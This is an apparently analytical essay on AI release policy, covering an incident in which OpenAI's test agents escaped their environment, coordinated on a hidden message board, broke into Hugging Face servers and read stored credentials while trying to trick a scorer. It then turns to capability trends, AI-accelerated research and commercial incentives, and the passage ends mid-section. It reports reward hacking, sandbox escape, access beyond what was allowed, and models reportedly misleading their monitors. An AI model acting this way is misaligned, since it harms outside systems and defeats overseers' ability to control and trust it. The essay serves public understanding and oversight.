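In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks largely on their own, when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the attack came mainly from a research model that the company had never intended to release. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, carried out an outside investigation. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in it, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and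 collaboration* that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of the tasks may have had no solution. The agents rarely gave up. Many looked for ways to cheat, got out of the test environment and shared what they found on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Greenblatt counts about 1,200 agents on the board between 7 and 13 July, 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

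The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Most already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject those answers, so the attack did not improve their scores. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Still, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets, such as login credentials, stored in OpenAI's own systems.

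OpenAI had about two months of warning. On 12 May, during training, an agent left the first message for other agents on a message board. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the board, but those on call let the test continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the security team closed off some of their access and restarted the tests. The leaders responsible did not know about the board or understand its significance.

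Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and the company linked it to the break-in the next day. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI had run the test with weaker safeguards than its customers get. It later found that ChatGPT's standard set-up could make the model more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. OpenAI also had systems to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used them here. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

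Other developers have had similar problems. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

### Whether earlier public releases could have given warning

Companies that had watched their public models cheat already had general reason to expect a stronger one to cheat more ambitiously. Developers have known for at least a decade that AI systems sometimes cheat to get a higher score, and current models still do. OpenAI says that most of this cheating is simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website, but that it has become more complex as models have become more capable.

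Public use would have been much less likely to reveal this danger. Customers rarely set hundreds of agents to work for days on tasks that may be impossible, on shared equipment and with reduced safeguards. The usual safeguards would also prevent most cases. If a model attacks outside systems once in 10,000 tasks under test conditions, and safeguards make this a hundred times rarer, it would happen once in a million tasks for customers. Very wide use might still expose it, but probably as scattered cases that would show little of what hundreds of agents could do together.

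Public release also comes too late to give the first warning about a new model, because the company trains and tests it beforehand. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He argues that a capable model with bad aims will already do harm during training or internal tests. He may be overstating the point, since the espionage campaign of 2025 did depend on a released model. But his argument applies well to the Hugging Face attack, and it supports some evaluators' view that outside testing should begin during training. Some outside testers now get only days with a model before its release, down from weeks.

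In both the attack and the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's staff noticed a problem in time and the company went ahead anyway. A public release can help, because users who complain openly are harder to overlook than a few uneasy testers. But nobody outside OpenAI could see the message board, and the first outsider to raise the alarm was the victim of the attack.

### Learning from disclosure instead

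Developers may learn more from what a company publishes about its internal failures than from a release. OpenAI found that during one training run it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment, which may have encouraged the later attack. Customers were unlikely to discover this by using the finished model.

As a result, OpenAI paused some training and changed several procedures. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in tests. Staff who receive the most severe alerts should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. Other companies can adopt these changes without first having an accident themselves.

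The weakness of disclosure is that the company decides how much to disclose. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI published 37 pages on the attack and that METR and Redwood published 91. But OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June and much of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies from their review.

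According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and the company gave them about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment and said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted. The public therefore has good independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but only OpenAI's account of why staff missed the warnings and how well the usual safeguards would have worked.

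OpenAI also had less choice about disclosing this incident than it would with others, because Hugging Face had already reported the break-in. If agents misbehave only on their developer's own computers, there is no outside victim to report it. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

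Disclosure does less to help the rest of society adapt. A hospital's security team can read that agents may work together to break into a system, but it can't use an unreleased model to check its own defences. But disclosure may be enough for public oversight. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents, all in response to reports about a model the public had never used.

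Disclosure also depends on the company knowing what its models did. OpenAI reconstructed much of the July attack from the agents' written reasoning. In November, Business Standard relayed an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some advanced internal models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or writing misleading explanations for the people who monitor them. If that is right, a company could disclose everything it knew about an incident and still mislead the public about the cause.

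## Whether capability grows in steps small enough to adapt to

OpenAI expects the lessons of each release to carry over to the next because it sees progress towards AGI as continuous. But people who call AI progress continuous may mean different things, and they often offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

People who say AI capability grows gradually may mean that inputs such as computing power, and models' average test scores, rise smoothly. They may also mean that each ability improves gradually, so that any model that does something well had a predecessor that did it moderately well, or that the effects on society grow gradually. Average scores can rise smoothly while a single ability appears within months, and an ability can improve for years with little effect until it becomes good enough to use. Iterative deployment depends mostly on gradual abilities and gradual effects,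 because a bank or a hospital has to adapt to particular things that AI can do.

### Average scores have risen steadily

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. It assumes a model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(a(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

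Since September 2024, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, close to the 15 points assumed in the adaptation model above. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose seven times, or about once every six weeks. The average step was 1.8 points and the largest was 3.2. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists its score as 167, about 4.5 points above Fable 5. By this measure, the public has been getting frequent, small improvements, as OpenAI's policy recommends. But Epoch's 90% confidence intervals for the most recent record-holders are about six points wide, so the size of any single step is uncertain.

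A larger jump came in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. That December, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), while the best non-reasoning model scored 135.2. Non-reasoning models were improving by about six points a year, so o1 was more than a year ahead of them. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

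Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress has sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The three measures that accelerated draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

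An ECI point also has no fixed meaning outside the index. Benchmark writers choose tasks that current models do badly on, and the assumed S-shaped curve determines how many ECI points a given rise in benchmark score adds. The straight line is good evidence that models keep getting better at the tests people write for them, but a ten-point rise from 160 could add much more danger than a ten-point rise from 130 did.

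### Single abilities can arrive within months

Under the formula behind the index, abilities can appear suddenly. With a steepness of 1, a model scores 12% on a benchmark if its capability is two units below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% if the two are equal, and 88% if its capability is two units above. On a steeper benchmark, a smaller gain in capability takes a model from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything.

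Long tasks have a similar effect. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish fewer than 1% of these tasks. At 99% it will finish 37% of them, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. A slight improvement in a model that was already good at single steps can therefore look like a new ability to someone who measures finished tasks. Breaking into a company's network is a task of this kind, although an attacker can often recover from a mistake.

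ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest recent example. This test, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts models in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules they have to work out. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September using the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The rise took less than six months, and the best ECI score rose by only about eight points in that time.

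Even here there was an intermediate step, since the July result gave anyone who saw it six weeks' notice that models were becoming good at this. But on the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, which included features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. Better software around a model can therefore sharply improve its abilities. If the model is already public, this can happen without a new release for society to prepare for.

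In the more dangerous area of cyber capability, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that two models from 2026 had exceeded the trend it had drawn from earlier ones. Two models are too few to show whether progress has sped up or made a single jump. Either way, defenders who planned by the old trend would have prepared for weaker attackers than they now face.

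Some apparent jumps may be measurement error. METR estimates the length of programming tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, which had come out two months earlier. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. The true gain could have been nothing or several times the estimate. Jumps are generally hard to detect early because existing tests measure the newest models worst.

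### An ability matters once it is good enough to use

Suppose a task takes an employee four hours, and checking a model's attempt takes one. If the attempt is wrong, the employee has to do the whole task anyway. With a model that succeeds 20% of the time, each task takes 4.2 hours on average, so the model isn't worth using. At 30%, the average falls to 3.8 hours and it becomes worth using. This modest improvement makes the model useful to everyone whose tasks take about this long to do and check.

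Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, described something like this in January 2026. He felt that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025, had improved incrementally but crossed "an invisible capability line" beyond which many harder coding problems became feasible. In Epoch's table, Opus 4.5 scores almost exactly the same as GPT-5, released more than three months earlier. One programmer's impression is weak evidence, but it shows how a model can change someone's work without setting a new record on the index.

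How reliable a model must be to be useful depends on the user. A company that has to check every answer needs a fairly reliable model. A criminal who can try a thousand targets, and loses little when an attempt fails, may profit from a model that succeeds one time in a hundred. Attackers may therefore find a new ability useful before most legitimate users do. This would make early releases less helpful as preparation, since the businesses that most need to prepare would still find the model too unreliable to use.

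Users' costs and habits vary, so the effect on the whole economy is smoother than the effect on any one user. The steady growth in business use described above is consistent with this. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are different because a few capable users could do much of the harm without waiting for everyone else to catch up.

### OpenAI's measurements of prediction

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a simpler way to track the growth of AI. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Developers then make it more useful with other methods, including training by reward. Pachocki argues that most new abilities come from pretraining and that later stages mainly bring them out.

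OpenAI tracks this by testing how well each base model predicts text it was not trained on. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, its log-perplexity over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A perfect predictor would score 0, so lower is better. The table below converts Pachocki's figures into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct token. The conversion assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

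| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, capable of fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, able to benefit from reasoning in writing |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
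| 0.70 to 0.68 | 50–51% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

The improvement in prediction looks small compared with the change in what the models can do. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when, according to Pachocki, an upgrade to a model at about 0.76 began to produce important results one after another. He says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He does not know what will appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and says OpenAI may not be testing for it today.

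Progress on this measure has also sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the scores that OpenAI published for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The best-fitting line falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

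If Pachocki is right, his account weakens the case for iterative deployment that his own company made in 2025. Seeing how people use a model at 0.80 may teach developers little about abilities that first appear at 0.70. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment, which developers use to learn from each release, to work less well at that level, and models to become better at recognising when they are being tested. He therefore calls for shared limits on development.

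### How much perplexity can tell outsiders

The measure's main weakness is that it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledges. Reasoning in writing greatly improves what a model can do without changing its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period, OpenAI's models gained about 27 points on the ECI, so judging by perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of their progress.

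The two measures also diverge in 2026. Perplexity began to fall much faster in February, while the best ECI score stayed close to its existing trend into the summer. Better base models may take time to turn into better products, or gains from pretraining may have replaced earlier gains from reasoning. Or one of the measures may be misleading.

Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data, meaning text kept out of training for use in testing. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI made the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. The test text is OpenAI's own code, so the scores could improve faster than general ability if newer models had trained on more code of a similar kind. Pachocki chose this text because OpenAI relies on it most, but he says it is a poor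 guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had different training data.

Comparing companies is harder still because they use different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose a model's total surprise on a sentence, the sum of −ln p, is 12. If one tokeniser splits the sentence into 12 tokens, the log-perplexity is 1.0. If another splits it into 16, the log-perplexity is 0.75, although the model predicts the sentence no better. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit than they are. The same problem may affect OpenAI's own graph, because the company changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it.

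Developers can fix the tokeniser problem fairly simply by dividing the total surprise by the number of characters or bytes in the text, which do not depend on the tokeniser, as *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* explains. Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's tokeniser and test set. It reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, which it considers roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Other companies would need a shared test set and would have to keep it out of their training data.

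Even an accurate score would not show that a certain level of perplexity causes a certain ability. Measures of AI models all tend to improve over time, so any two will move together. Mowshowitz questions how strong the causal link is. Pachocki also chose his thresholds after the abilities had appeared. The range from 0.70 to 0.68 is a better test because he named it in advance, but he did not say which abilities should appear there, so almost any impressive new one could seem to confirm his prediction.

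Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible score. That floor is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low it is. If he is right, a graph of perplexity could flatten while capability jumps continued or grew.

### How AI research could shorten the time between steps

The steps could also come closer together if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Suppose a developer needs six months for one step, and each new model lets it do research 25% faster than the last one did. The next three steps would take 4.8, 3.8 and 3.1 months. Even if each step were no larger than the one before, society would have less and less time to adapt.

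This result depends on each step needing the same amount of research. If each step needed 40% more research than the last, the intervals would lengthen from 6 months to 6.7 and then 7.5, even if research sped up as before. The main disagreement about the feedback loop is therefore whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

Parts of the work that AI cannot speed up also limit the loop. If AI speeds up four fifths of a project tenfold but the last fifth takes as long as before, perhaps because researchers are waiting for experiments to run, the project finishes only about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the four fifths took no time at all, the project would finish only five times as fast.

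The best outside evidence comes from METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The German-language report *KI macht sich selber besser*, from stol.it, puts AI's share at perhaps 80%, a figure METR called uncertain. If that share is right, then on a simple reading AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

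METR also saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, and judged that AI's contribution was growing. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as without AI, twice the figure for an earlier model a few months before. These are informal self-estimates, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. The gap between twelve times and 1.9 times is also a reason to think that something other than employees' working speed limits progress, such as the time or computing power that experiments take.

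METR has so far found a speed-up but not a feedback loop. In a feedback loop, AI's help would keep making progress faster. A single estimate of 1.9 could also describe a one-time change to a faster but steady pace. A similar change happened in 2024, when reasoning models roughly doubled the rate of progress. Epoch attributed that acceleration to changes in how developers trained and ran their models. Humans still direct the research at Anthropic, and METR found no major autonomous contributions by AI to the key stages of training.

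OpenAI explains its own acceleration differently. Pachocki attributes the faster fall in perplexity mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. The causes may differ between the two companies, but AI's contribution is hard to separate from that of the researchers who use it, so one or both attributions could be wrong.

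Outsiders cannot easily tell whether capability grows in steps small enough to adapt to. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, the details could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

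Part of the acceleration is visible only inside the company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. He argues that this reading fails once the latest internal models are included. The absence of internal models would also help explain why Epoch's line, which follows released models, has stayed fairly straight.

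Pachocki thinks pretraining research could change as suddenly as mathematics did, possibly as soon as 2027. The comparison is imperfect because, as he says, AI research depends more on experiments, and a good idea alone does not shorten a training run. But he points out that researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, and a model might find many of them quickly. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, though probably not fast enough to make the full acceleration safe.

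If progress stays 1.9 times as fast, a company that wants to keep the capability gain between public releases at its old size will have to release models nearly twice as often. Each model would then be in public use for about half as long before its successor came out, and society's average shortfall in the adaptation model above would still be 1.9 times as large. The alternative is to let unreleased models accumulate. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had released none of them when METR published its findings.

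## Why selling access keeps releases coming

Anthropic could earn nothing from customers on its three unreleased models until it released them. Selling access gives AI companies a reason to release models even if OpenAI's arguments about safety are wrong.

### What a release is worth to a company

On commercial grounds alone, a company should release a new model if

extra sales + user data + recruitment and influence > help to rivals + expected liability + value of the computing power used.

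Each term is the difference between releasing the new model and continuing to sell only the previous one.

Extra sales are probably the largest gain, and they come mostly from businesses. *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* (Ryan, 2026) reports that enterprise customers now bring in the bulk of OpenAI's revenue, up from 30% in earlier periods. Ordinary users help win these customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a description of consumers as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. People who like Claude at home urge their employers to buy it. A company that gave its best model only to vetted businesses would lose some of this free advertising.

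Users also show a developer which answers they accept and what work they want done. The developer already gets such data from the previous model, so a release adds only data on what people do with the new abilities. Officials probably listen more to a developer whose model is widely used. The argument that releases help with recruiting is weaker, because well-known researchers have been leaving large companies for new laboratories, most of which sell nothing.

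But a release also lets rivals study the model and exposes the company to lawsuits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the filing is about risks, including lawsuits over harm Anthropic's models cause. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, quotes the filing's warning that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Anthropic also told investors that it might discover some of a model's abilities only after deployment, and then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense.

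Withholding a model removes only part of this liability. Advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Their complaint is about building the models, and an unreleased model can also harm outsiders, as happened in the Hugging Face attack.

### Rivals set the cost of withholding

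A company that withholds its newest model can still sell the previous one, so it gives up only the extra revenue the new model would have earned. Most customers will stay if no rival has anything better than the old model, but they have a reason to leave if a rival offers something as good as the withheld one.

In November, for example, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company's annualised revenue had been close to $50 billion at the end of September. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). These figures are uncertain, since Axios, also citing unnamed sources, had put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion in September.

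Suppose OpenAI has sales of $50 billion a year and withholds a new model for six months. If no rival beats its previous model, assume the new one would have raised sales by 10%. If a rival matches the new model, assume releasing it would have kept sales level, but without it OpenAI loses a fixed share of its remaining sales at the start of each month. These percentages are illustrative.

| Situation | Sales lost over six months | Annual rate of sales after six months |
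|---|---|---|
| No rival beats the previous model | $2.5 billion | $50 billion |
| A rival matches the new model; 5% of sales leave each month | $4.0 billion | $36.8 billion |
| A rival matches the new model; 10% of sales leave each month | $7.4 billion | $26.6 billion |

OpenAI could afford any of these losses for six months, since it says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. The lower rate of sales at the end of those six months matters more. OpenAI is raising money at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its annualised revenue. If investors kept to that multiple, a fall in annualised revenue to $36.8 billion would cut the company's value by about $330 billion, about 80 times the sales it had lost by then. Investors do not price companies so mechanically, and some might value a strong unreleased model, but a company planning to list its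 shares has good reason to fear even a slow loss of customers.

OpenAI's autumn sales are a rough test of whether withholding a strong model slows growth. Sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stayed flat for two months. The Journal's sources largely blame the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2, but GPT-6.2 Astra arrived only near the end of that period, so OpenAI spent most of it selling its September models. In late October, Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model on offer. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore be part of the reason sales stalled.

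One of the sources said November's figure was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. If withholding the model caused the entire gap, it was costing OpenAI about $1 billion a month by the end of November. That estimate is probably too high, since GPT-6.2 did not increase sales much after its release.

Anthropic had a similar experience in the third quarter. Its revenue rose 47% from the second quarter, though Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed partly because people disliked several of its models while GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Customers who stop choosing a company for new work may not leave it quickly, and rapid growth in demand can make the loss of those who do leave hard to see in its revenue.

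### Investors, listings and short leads

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX, which also develops AI, raised in June.

OpenAI has not gone public and now expects to list in the first half of 2027. In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety, and said he wanted to focus on OpenAI's mission without the challenges of a newly public company, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) adds that OpenAI is seeking at most $20 billion from private investors, down from $30 billion, because interest fell short of expectations.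 OpenAI therefore has its trouble raising money to consider, as well as safety, in delaying a listing.

Both companies have promised to pay for enormous amounts of computing power:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, annual rate | $68 billion (third quarter × 4, from its filing) | $50 billion (end of November, unnamed sources) |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
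| Commitments, mostly for computing | $895 billion | About $750 billion by 2030 |
| Stock listing | November 2026 | Expected in first half of 2027 |

Anthropic's figures come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and OpenAI's loss comes from Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of its commitments within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, enough to get through a delayed release. It could not sustain years of flat sales, because it cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts.

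Shareholders cannot simply vote to make Anthropic release a model. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against its mission (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Investors can still sell their shares, which would make employees poorer and new capital more expensive.

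Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, in remarks published in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The money from the listing makes that promise easier to keep, but he made it on the company's first day of trading, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

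Companies also have little time to profit from a lead. On Epoch's index, a record score has lasted only about six weeks on average. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in the tests cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. If a company is three months ahead of its rivals and withholds its model for three months, they may have caught up by the time it releases the model. So if a company plans to sell a model at all, it does better to sell it early.

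Developers who publish their weights limit how much a company gains by delaying a release. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a company's unreleased model is two months ahead of anything the public can use, that estimate implies an open-weight model would match it in about six months.

That lag is an average across many tests, so a particular ability may take longer to spread. Epoch also measured it while companies were selling access to their best models, which open-weight developers could study. The lag might grow if all the leading companies stopped selling access, but one company stopping would change little, because developers could still study the others' models.

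### Where the commercial case weakens

Most customers may not need the strongest model. Tom's Hardware reports that cheaper models that are good enough are rapidly gaining popularity and putting pressure on OpenAI's prices. The day after OpenAI announced it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of its flagship's price. If cheaper models meet nearly all demand, a company can keep its strongest model to itself, sell smaller ones distilled from it, and lose few sales. The surge after GPT-6 suggests that demand for the strongest models was still considerable in September, but the response to GPT-6.2 suggests that a new version does not always benefit from that demand.

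Scarce computing power has a similar effect. A company whose chips are all busy cannot serve a new model without taking chips from something else. If the new model needs three times as much computing power per answer and customers will pay only twice as much for it, each chip earns a third less. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst warns that data centre delays could force Anthropic to limit usage. A company short of chips may want to use its best model only for its most valuable work, including its own research.

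Rivals can also copy a model by sending it a large number of questions and training their own model on the answers, without seeing the original's weights. Anthropic has detected this practice, known as illicit distillation, on its strongest models. If copying lets a rival catch up in four months instead of eight, the released model has half as long to earn a premium. Withholding a model helps only while it is better than every model rivals can already question, so it protects a clear leader far more than a company in a close race.

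Some of the biggest customers are also rivals. The New Republic reports that two clients account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue and are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, which both develop their own models. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register's observation that Anthropic also depends on such competitors for much of its computing power. Refusing them the newest model would protect Anthropic's lead but risk a large share of its revenue and perhaps some of its suppliers' goodwill.

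A company could avoid having its model copied by selling what the model produces instead of access to it. It might use an unreleased model to design drugs or trade securities, and outsiders would see only the drugs or the trades. Secrecy helps even more in trading, because an advantage shrinks when other firms have it. These businesses would have to become very large to replace sales of access. Advertising, which needs a large audience but not the strongest model, brings OpenAI about $3 billion a year, or 6% of its revenue.

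An agreement among the leading companies would weaken the case more directly. If they all withheld their strongest models, customers would have nowhere better to go, so each company would lose the extra sales but keep its customers, as in the first row of the example above. This may be why executives who want to slow down keep asking others to join them. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will not slow the frontier by itself. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman argues for common standards among laboratories and says OpenAI should not deploy a model without a credible case that people can control it.

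Such an agreement would be hard to keep, since the first company to break it would win customers from the others. It would also need to cover developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejecting a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". And companies might agree to train models more slowly without agreeing to withhold them, which would leave them with fewer new models to release but just as much reason to release each one.

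### A company without a product

Investors will sometimes fund a laboratory that releases nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded SSI in June 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, puts SSI's reported funding at $8 billion.

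SSI may not stay an exception for long. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that in late August an investor said SSI's first model was days away, while others were pressing for a product. No launch appears to have followed, and Singh's October article mentions no SSI product.

The sums are also small compared with those of the companies that sell access. SSI's entire funding would cover about six weeks of the payments Anthropic owes over the next year. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories, fewer than 35% of which had commercial offerings. Together, the 29 had raised $23 billion, less than a third of what Anthropic raised in its listing. Investors have so far funded research at this scale without releases, but a laboratory would need far more money, and probably customers, to match the largest companies' computing power.

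## Why a company might keep its best model for its own research

Safe Superintelligence can keep its models in house because it has no customers to lose. A company with tens of billions of dollars in sales needs a better reason, and it would have one if its best model sped up AI research so much that exclusive use of the model was worth more than selling access to it.

### How exclusive use could become worth more than sales

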